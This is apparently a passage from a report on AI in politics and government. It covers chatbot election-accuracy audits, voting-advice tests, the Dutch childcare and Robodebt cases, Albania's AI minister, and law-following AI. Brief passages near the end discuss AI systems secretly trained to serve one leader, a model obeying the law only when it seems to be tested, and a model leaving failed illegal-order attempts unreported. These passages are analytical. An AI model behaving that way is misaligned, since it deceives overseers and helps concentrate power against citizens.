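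Several groups repeated the exercise before the midterms, with very different results. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models on the rules of ten states for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a larger study of seven AI services and 63 close races, which Gardner (2026) summarises in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Kevin Greene, a Princeton researcher, focused on when, where and how people can vote, as Bode and Groome (2026) explain in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers only ChatGPT and Google's AI. The company Forum AI tested four chatbots on news topics including elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle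 With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Greene | An inaccurate answer about voting | 5–8% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| IFPG, October sample | An outdated or inaccurate answer about voting | 13.9% |
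| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | As above, or an incomplete or unclear one | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. The failure rate reported by De la Fuente and colleagues falls from 29% to 12%, close to IFPG's figure, when it excludes correct answers that left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Forum AI's 90% also includes accurate answers that it considered biased or badly sourced.

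The choice of chatbots explains much of the remaining difference between the studies. In the IFPG study, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If all seven services answered the same number of questions, the average failure rate excluding Claude and Copilot was about 8%, at the upper end of Greene's range. States United tested only services from OpenAI and Google, whose models also did best in de la Fuente and colleagues' audit.

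The questions also differed. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with new rules, lawsuits or a history of controversy, where an old answer is most likely to be wrong, and they warn against treating their results as a national average. They asked each question once and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the safeguards in companies' consumer products. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings NPR published, which included the IFPG study.

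Some errors could have kept people from voting. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4, a day late, and Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. IFPG classed 5.9% of answers about voting as likely to mislead someone in this way. If 8% of adults each asked one such question, about one adult in 200 would have received a potentially harmful answer. Far fewer would have lost their vote, because many would have found the right date elsewhere. The audits compare chatbots' answers with the official rules. A fairer test of the chatbots' effect would compare them with whatever voters would otherwise have consulted, such as a neighbour or an old leaflet.

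Chatbots performed worse in Spanish than in English in all three audits that compared the two. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish ones. In the IFPG study, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Greene found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A single national accuracy figure does not show this gap, which could matter in states such as Arizona and Nevada, where elections are often close.

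Accuracy improved in States United's tests. The first round, in late 2025, found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT, and the second, in early 2026, found none. But States United pointed out that the chatbots were inconsistent in directing people to official state sources and often relied on crowdsourced websites instead. This left some voters with no easy way to check for a recent change.

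Chatbots handled false claims about elections much better. De la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics such as noncitizen voting and hacked voting machines, and no model endorsed the false claim in more than 4% of its English answers. In 2024, many people had feared the opposite. Journalists and officials have debunked the well-known conspiracy theories many times, and models can draw on that text, whereas a county's new deadline may appear on only one web page.

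### Did chatbots favour a party?

An accurate answer can still favour one side by what it emphasises. Answers may also depend on who is asking, because many chatbots have a "memory" of a user's earlier conversations. A team at Princeton tested this in the four days before the midterms, with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the preliminary results.

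Participants put the same scripted questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions showed how much the answers varied by chance. Two AI models then rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no information about which answers had used memory.

Memory moved the answers by an average of 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. In one example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with memory on. A move towards the user's party can also make an answer more balanced, as when a Republican in Ohio received an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on.

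The 0.10 SD is the change in the answers, and the effect on users' opinions is likely to be even smaller. Because Democrats and Republicans were pushed in opposite directions, much of any effect on the election result would cancel out. The division between them could still grow, as Egorov and Sonin predict when advisers tell people what they want to hear.

The Princeton team found no substantial difference in the sources ChatGPT cited with memory on. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) found large differences in a more artificial test, which gave six models the same search results and planted short statements in their memory. A stated preference for one publisher made it 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A statement of distrust in mainstream media increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points.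 Few real users are likely to have such explicit statements in memory, which may be why the Princeton team saw so little change.

In the Princeton study, ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. But when NPR tested five chatbots, four gave its reporters lists of candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The two results are compatible because NPR's reporters pressed the chatbots for an answer, while the Princeton team only recorded replies to its scripted questions. Voters can usually get a recommendation by pressing for one, but they usually won't get one from casual questions.

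### Voting advice in Germany and the Netherlands

Millions of voters in Germany and the Netherlands already get this kind of help from voting advice applications, which compare a user's answers on a list of issues with the parties' positions. The German Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer collect those positions from the parties themselves and publish how they calculate a match.

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and a similar tool, Kieskompas. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). Several smaller parties hardly ever came first, even for a voter who agreed with them on everything (University of Amsterdam, 2025). The authority didn't think the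 bias was deliberate (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

The centrist party D66 won the most votes, although the chatbots seldom recommended it. So the chatbots didn't decide the election, but D66 might have won even more votes without them.

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) reported more favorable results from Germany. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 election on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how much each person cared about each issue. They then measured each person's distance from each party by multiplying the gap between their positions on an issue by the importance the person gave it, and adding up the results for the three issues. For example, a voter at 9 on the 11-point immigration scale who gives the issue an importance of 5 is 5 × 2 = 10 away from a party at 7 and 5 × 1 = 5 away from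 a party at 10. The best match is the party with the smallest total distance.

Gemini recommended the party that best matched their views, based on political scientists' ratings of the parties, to just under 70% of people. If they had followed its advice, just over half of them would have voted for a party closer to their views than the one they chose, and about 12% for one further away. The least politically interested people gained 43% more than the most interested. Conventional voting advice applications mainly attract educated people who follow politics, so a chatbot could help many of the voters who don't use them.

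Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of people, compared with 19% under the expert ratings, and the left-wing Die Linke to only 2% rather than 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose best match was another right-wing party. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the text that models learn from, which would also fit the Dutch results. Neither they nor voters can confirm this. The test covered only three issues, so it left out most of what people consider when they choose a party, including whether they trust it.

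Specialised services such as wahl.chat in Germany and ElectoMate in the Netherlands use language models to explain party programmes. Their reliability depends partly on how clearly the parties state their positions. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three general models short passages on German and Dutch parties' positions and scored how faithfully, neutrally and cautiously the models reported those positions. In the German tests, the average score was 97% when the passage was clear. It fell to 85% when the passage was vague and 80% when two passages contradicted each other, partly because the models filled the gaps with what they already associated with the party. Manifestos are often vague on purpose, so a chatbot may make a party's promise sound firmer than it is. The models also tended to soften strong language, which could make an extreme party sound more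 moderate than it is.

### Rules for AI in elections

Companies have set some rules of their own, with mixed success. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when asked explicitly. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tested would usually give a recommendation if pressed. OpenAI also promised to send Americans who asked about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, but Proof News found that its model didn't.

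Stricter refusals would also have drawbacks. A chatbot that won't discuss parties can't help the uninterested voters who gained most in the German study, and a Spanish speaker who gets no answer about registration may give up. There is a good case for refusing to pick a candidate while explaining where each one stands, but the Princeton study suggests that even such explanations can favor one side.

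Bode and Groome note that the United States has no federal law on AI in elections. By 2025 more than half of the states had laws on political deepfakes, most of which require labels or ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election. These laws are vulnerable in court because political speech has strong constitutional protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes for violating free speech, and also struck down a law requiring large platforms to remove them. Laws that only require labels are easier to defend, but most of these rules cover advertisements and don't address the accuracy of chatbots' answers.

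The European Union's AI Act goes further and treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. This may not cover a general chatbot whose maker has no such intention, even if millions of people ask it about political parties. A separate EU law requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections, but Peters and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard way to test the models.

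Officials could fix some errors without any new law. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology found very little contact between AI companies and election offices. A regular channel for reporting changed deadlines would address the outdated answers. Election offices could also make their websites easier for chatbots to read, as de la Fuente and colleagues recommend.

### Why nobody knows how many votes AI changed

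Nobody has measured how many votes AI changed in any of these elections. Campaigns aim their advertisements at close races, so a comparison of places with and without AI advertisements would mostly show how those places already differed. Chatbots became available everywhere at once, so there is no region without them to use as a comparison. People who ask chatbots about politics also differ from those who don't, and the secret ballot hides how anyone in either group voted.

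Researchers could measure some effects if campaigns and companies cooperated. American states keep public records of who voted, though not for whom. A campaign could use AI to text a random half of its list and compare turnout with the other half. A chatbot company could vary how prominently it links to official voting sites, and researchers could compare turnout among consenting users who saw different versions. Neither design would show whether a slanted answer changed someone's choice of candidate. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring so that the public has a say in how AI affects politics. Monitoring would at least record what chatbots told voters, which nobody can reconstruct after a company changes its model.

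Courts may have to rule on elections before anyone has better evidence of how such campaigns affect votes. Romania's judges annulled a vote without an estimate of how many people the TikTok campaign had persuaded. A court hearing a similar complaint about AI could decide whether a campaign had broken the rules, but it would have no reliable way to tell whether the violation had changed who won.

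## Observed government: AI in offices, courts and police forces

Most of what a government does to its citizens happens between elections, when officials decide who gets a benefit, who wins a contract and whom to arrest. Governments have been automating parts of this work with software for decades. Investigators have examined two older systems, one in the Netherlands and one in Australia, much more thoroughly than anyone has yet examined a government's use of language models.

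### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. From about 2011, the tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims to check. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect claims and used citizenship as an indicator, so it flagged foreign applicants for closer scrutiny. This account comes from the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

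The model only selected claims, and the worst harm came from what officials did next. They read the law as requiring parents who couldn't document part of a claim to repay the whole year's allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share would owe all of it, and officials could go back five years. Between 2012 and 2019, they labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, a label that later proved unjustified in 94% of cases. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), though the debts may not have caused every removal.

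Correction was slow despite clear warnings. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and the tax authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo describing serious problems. Parliament didn't receive the full memo until December 2020. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the highest administrative court sided with the tax authority until October 2019, when it began to require proportionate repayments. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure, and the government resigned in January 2021.

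By the end of 2025, officials had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report that Palmen signed as the junior minister now in charge of compensation. The true number of victims may be much lower. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the ministry paid at least 20,000 people who weren't victims, again despite warnings from officials. In February 2026 the cabinet told the Dutch parliament that it still aimed to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027.

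### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme followed fixed rules with no room for individual circumstances, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It involved no machine learning. Welfare payments depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered much longer periods. The software spread this income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

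A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income while she claimed. The software would divide her A$26,000 by 26 and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit was A$500 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she would seem to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. She would get a bill for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

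Staff had previously used such mismatches to pick about 20,000 cases a year to investigate by hand. Robodebt instead required recipients to explain the mismatch, and charged them if they didn't. The department wanted to start as many cases in a week as it usually did in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). RNZ (2025) reports that a royal commission found the Robodebt scheme had caused several suicides.

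Government lawyers doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging, and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A tribunal that heard appeals rejected averaging many times, but its rulings helped only the people who had appealed. The government stopped averaging in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

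A class action settled for A$112 million in 2021. The following year a newly elected government set up the royal commission, which uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The documents led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme started, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Ministers had hoped that Robodebt and related measures would save A$1.7 billion. Cancelled debts, refunds and compensation come to about A$2.4 billion, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*.

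Any clerk could have done the same faulty arithmetic, but automation allowed the department to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people without paying anyone to look at their payslips. Kulveit and colleagues hope that the people who carry out a policy will question it. Some did, but human staff are a weak protection if their managers can ignore them. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, complained to the head of her department in 2017, and the scheme ran for more than two years longer.

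### AI that drafts and cuts rules

Governments are using language models to review regulations and planning to use them to draft new ones. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting unit, to use an AI tool to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations. According to the unit's slides, the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors, including objecting to correct legal wording. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US transportation department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect.

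In both cases, the AI writes a draft and an official signs it. How much the official decides depends on how carefully they read the draft, and a department that wants rules written in minutes is unlikely to spend months checking them.

Legislators can also approve AI's work without knowing it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law protecting residents from charges for stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. Still, the councillors could read the text and vote against it. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, but its parliament is only advisory.

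There is little evidence on how good such drafts are. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models descriptions of 15 Romanian legislative changes and asked them to write an official explanation for each. Another model scored the results against the real explanations. The three best models averaged about 4.6 out of 5, and the three open models scored between 3.75 and 4.0.

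These scores are less impressive than they look, because the model acting as judge never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer answers, and the study did not compare the models with human staff. All the models did best on routine changes, such as those that bring EU directives into national law, and worst on changes that depended on local politics, such as setting aside money for a particular religious institution. Claude Haiku 4.5 was good at identifying the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates. A busy legislator could easily miss these errors in a well-organised memo.

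More importantly, the study tested whether models could reproduce the reasons politicians gave in public, not whether they could draft a law that works or explain how a bill would affect people. A model that can produce such reasons would be very useful to a minister who wants a respectable justification for a bad bill.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. DW reports that he promised it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot for government services. A decree made Rama himself responsible for setting it up and running it. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella wasn't really part of the government.

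Nearly a year later, Rama was still saying that Diella would "eventually" help to evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). An IT expert told DW there was no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. The German Council on Foreign Relations was more favourable, saying in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial (cited in Charter 97, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Rama's description of its role in tenders as a future plan.

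Diella depends on AKSHI, the state IT agency that built and oversees it. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes that Diella completed its first year as a minister during this investigation. Even if the system worked as promised, whoever wrote its criteria or controlled its data could favour a bidder. That might be harder to detect than a bribe to an official, because every losing bidder would appear to have failed the same neutral test.

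Rama's recent claims are more modest. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said Diella was meant to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The government also planned to give 83 members of parliament AI assistants by the end of 2026. The assistants would summarise missed debates and suggest responses, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*. If members came to rely on them, the assistants could affect politics more than Diella has, because the government would be supplying advice to the parliament that is supposed to scrutinise it.

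### AI in the courts

Estonia's justice ministry has denied 2019 news stories that the country was building a "robot judge" for small claims. Courts elsewhere have used AI without announcing it. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, and later explained that a member of staff in each office had used AI to help draft them. In both cases a draft had gone out without the usual review.

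Experiments suggest that language models follow legal rules more strictly than judges do. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an imaginary war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent, while GPT-4o was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. In their second study, based on a car accident, GPT-5 followed the law every time and judges followed it about half the time.

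An unpopular defendant has good reason to want a judge who follows rules strictly. But the Dutch parents won because the highest administrative court abandoned its own interpretation of the law. A judge strongly attached to precedent, whether human or AI, might have kept ordering them to repay everything.

Real cases are also messier than written exercises. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly assigned whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation about releasing a defendant before trial. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations didn't make the judge's cash bail decisions significantly more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse. The algorithm was a simple scoring system rather than a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would perform.

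### Faster, fairer and more honest services

Automation can make government much better for people who now wait in queues or pay bribes. Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues studied biometric payment cards in a randomised trial covering about 19 million people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Workers on a public employment scheme received their wages faster, and officials stole less of the money. The cards didn't use AI in the modern sense, but they show that technology can reduce petty corruption by removing opportunities for it.

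The same researchers found worse results in Jharkhand, where the state required biometric checks for food rations. The checks alone didn't reduce corruption, and some people lost food they were entitled to. The Jharkhand project aimed mainly to prevent fraud, while the Andhra Pradesh project had aimed to improve delivery, and people without cards could still receive payments there.

AI can also find people who need help but haven't asked for it. During the pandemic, Togo used machine learning on mobile-phone and satellite data to choose poor people for cash payments. Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated that this approach wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer people than the geographic methods the government was considering. A full register of households would have been more accurate, but Togo didn't have one.

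There is less evidence that chatbots help in offices. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day, but an evaluation in the business department found no clear evidence that it raised productivity. In a 2025 survey reported by George and Klaus, only 4% of Californians said that AI had significantly improved their access to public services, and 37% didn't know.

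### Facial recognition and protest

Police use of AI matters for implicit alignment because a government that can easily prevent unrest has less reason to make concessions. The best-known evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of almost 3 million government contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They found that local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

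It was harder to find out whether the cameras reduced unrest, because places that expect unrest also buy more of them. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, because it affects how likely people are to protest and officials cannot control it. Weather that usually led to protests produced less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition.

This supports the idea that the technology deters protest, but it doesn't directly measure how many protests were prevented. Areas with more cameras may also have had more police officers, and the data miss any unrest that journalists didn't report. The firms that won the contracts produced about 49% more software in the two years afterwards, including products for commercial customers. Spending on repression can therefore lead to further advances in AI, whereas restricting people's freedom usually harms the economy.

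Xu Xu came closer to testing the argument from dependence in a 2021 article on an earlier digital surveillance system. Chinese counties adopted it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that didn't yet. After adoption, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a government that can identify its opponents can arrest them, so it no longer has to keep everyone fairly content. Counties didn't adopt the system at random, so other differences may explain part of the result. Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that better surveillance can make a government less generous to ordinary people.

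In later work, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the countries' institutions. The technology may not have caused the decline, because governments that are already becoming more repressive probably buy more surveillance equipment.

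Surveillance hasn't ended protest in China. In November 2022 crowds in several heavily monitored cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government abandoned most of them within weeks. Police reportedly used phone data and facial recognition to find participants afterwards. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights, counted 45% more protests in China in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Workers demanding unpaid wages held many of these protests, and officials may tolerate such workers more readily than critics of the Communist Party.

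Democracies also make mistakes with these tools, but victims have better ways to challenge them. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based on a facial-recognition match alone.

### Who put the mistakes right?

Voters did little to stop the Dutch and Australian schemes directly. The recognised Dutch victims amount to about one voter in 300, and Robodebt's victims to fewer than 3% of Australian voters. Australia's government won re-election in 2019 while Robodebt was still running. In the Netherlands, the four-party government resigned over the affair, but the same parties formed the next one. Elections had an important indirect effect in Australia, where the royal commission came only after a change of government.

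It was also difficult to hold anyone responsible. Dutch lawmakers wrote a harsh law, officials made it harsher, a model helped to choose the targets and judges upheld the result for years. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) concluded that all branches of government had failed, but that the rule of law eventually worked. In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department and one by misleading the ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

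The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, that departments explain the systems in plain language and release the rules behind them to independent experts, and that a public body audit the systems. Releasing the rules would have helped much with Robodebt, because an outsider could have spotted the averaging error in minutes. It would help less with a language model, because nobody can work out its behaviour by reading rules.

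Many of Robodebt's victims were poor and had recently been out of work, so they had little economic power over the government. They got their money back through tribunals, courts and a public inquiry, which is good evidence that explicit alignment can protect people whom the state doesn't particularly need. But the lawyers, judges and commissioners who helped them were all human, so these cases can't show whether a largely automated state would still respond to voters.

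## Legal analysis: constitutional limits when software replaces officials

South Korea's constitution came close to failing on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some members climbed fences to get in, and all 190 who reached the chamber voted to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he hadn't passed the order on. Yoon complied with the vote before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and in its judgment it partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly.

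Yoon failed because parliament could overrule him, officers didn't carry out his orders, judges rejected his reasons, and everyone treated the court's judgment as final. AI that obeyed whoever was in charge would weaken some of these restraints much more than others.

### Branches, reasons and court orders

A parliament's vote has the same legal force whether people or software run the ministries. But its members would find it harder to scrutinise the government if they relied on AI assistants that the government supplied, as members of Albania's parliament may. Parliaments and courts could buy their own systems, but because few companies make the best models, all three branches might end up with the same one.

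Governments must usually give reasons that a court can test. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the official reason for it looked contrived. The Court relied largely on officials' emails and testimony to reach that conclusion. When an AI writes the reasons for a decision, they may not match what led to it, and if nobody kept the AI's instructions, judges would have only those written reasons. A law requiring departments to keep every instruction and output could give courts better evidence than an official's memory, which could preserve and even strengthen this check on government.

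Court orders are more vulnerable because judges command no police and get much of their power from being able to punish officials personally. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes a prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. Even if the state is immune from lawsuits, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages for him. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue it, because US civil rights law allows claims only against a "person". The medical staff wouldn't be liable because the AI deceived them, and the state would still be immune. Automation would therefore leave the prisoner without a remedy unless a legislature made the state liable for its software.

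Automation could also make rulings more effective. When Australian tribunals rejected Robodebt's averaging, their decisions helped only the people who had appealed. If one system handled every claim, a department could apply a ruling to everyone within days. But if the department ignored the ruling, no clerk could apply it on her own initiative.

A court can cancel an unlawful refusal of benefits without deciding whether the software intended anything. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) is therefore too pessimistic about government decisions. It argues that law can't hold autonomous AI to account at all, because AI isn't a legal person and sanctions don't motivate it.

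### Officials and soldiers who refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument about refusal to cover coups. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and advanced AI could do the work of those who might refuse. The paper warns about AI workforces that are openly loyal to one leader, systems secretly trained to serve whoever trained them, and small groups with sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. An openly loyal workforce is the most direct threat to a constitution, because a head of government could demand one in the name of efficiency.

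Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each with a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If copies of one AI model replace all ten and the model always obeys, the order always succeeds. If the model instead refuses 95% of illegal orders and the copies all behave alike, the order succeeds only 5% of the time, so the model is a better safeguard than the officials against a single attempt. But a leader can reword the request and try again. With a 5% chance each time, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 64% of the time, and the model might not report the failed ones.

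When officials refuse an order, their refusal serves partly to warn the public. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than comply, and the next official in line carried out the order. Their refusal caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency within ten months. An AI system that refused in private would provide no such warning unless somebody outside the government could see its records.

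Human officials also defy lawful authority. Soldiers carry out most coups, and civil servants sometimes obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. If anyone could build a system that carried out every lawful order and no unlawful one, it would be better than most human bureaucracies.

### A duty on AI to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require such systems, at least in government. Their "law-following AI" would be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to break the law for them. Earlier proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, whereas language models can already read statutes and court rulings. Governments could bar other AI agents from sensitive jobs, and courts could cancel the orders those agents issued. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of a complete ban on AI in government, because citizens would miss out on better services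 and foreign rivals might not impose one.

The hardest problem is who decides what the law means. An AI agent that relied on its own reading might reach a radical conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which would keep human judges in charge as long as the prediction ignored the chance of bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. But many rules that bind a president never come before a court. The executive's own lawyers interpret those rules, and a US president can make their interpretation binding on the whole executive branch. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved the waterboarding of prisoners. An AI agent that had to accept their opinion would have helped with the waterboarding. But letting agents reject such opinions would let them overrule an elected government. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open, and it is the biggest weakness in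 their proposal. As a partial solution, AI agents could delay drastic, irreversible actions whose legality is seriously disputed until a court has ruled.

If every government system followed court rulings immediately, a single eccentric judge could also change how the whole state behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. But no panel could help if a ruler had already changed the law. An AI agent that followed only the letter of the law would enforce a statute postponing elections like any other, unless it also gave priority to the constitution.

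Enforcement is also difficult, partly because a model might obey the law only in situations that look like tests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical difficulties and the idea of giving AI legal duties without making it a legal person, for which Spanish law may offer a precedent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a court must first know which AI acted, when one task may involve dozens of short-lived copies from several companies. It proposes that AI agents act through a new kind of corporation with human owners, and that each valid action carry a digital certificate. A government could use a simpler version by attaching a responsible official's name to every action its software takes.

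### Rights to a human decision

Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted automated decisions that seriously affect people and involve no meaningful human role. It exempts some decisions, including those that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a parliament can still automate a benefits office. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole by ruling that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in a 2025 law, which allows most automated decisions if people can contest them and ask for human intervention.

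The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that governments use in benefits, policing, migration and the courts. It also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it may have little effect before then.

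A right to a human decision helps only if the human has the time and authority to disagree with the software. A caseworker who must approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Dutch officials themselves made the worst decisions in the childcare affair, so a human signature on each letter would not have protected the parents. A right of appeal to someone who reviews the evidence afresh and doesn't answer to the same manager gives much stronger protection.

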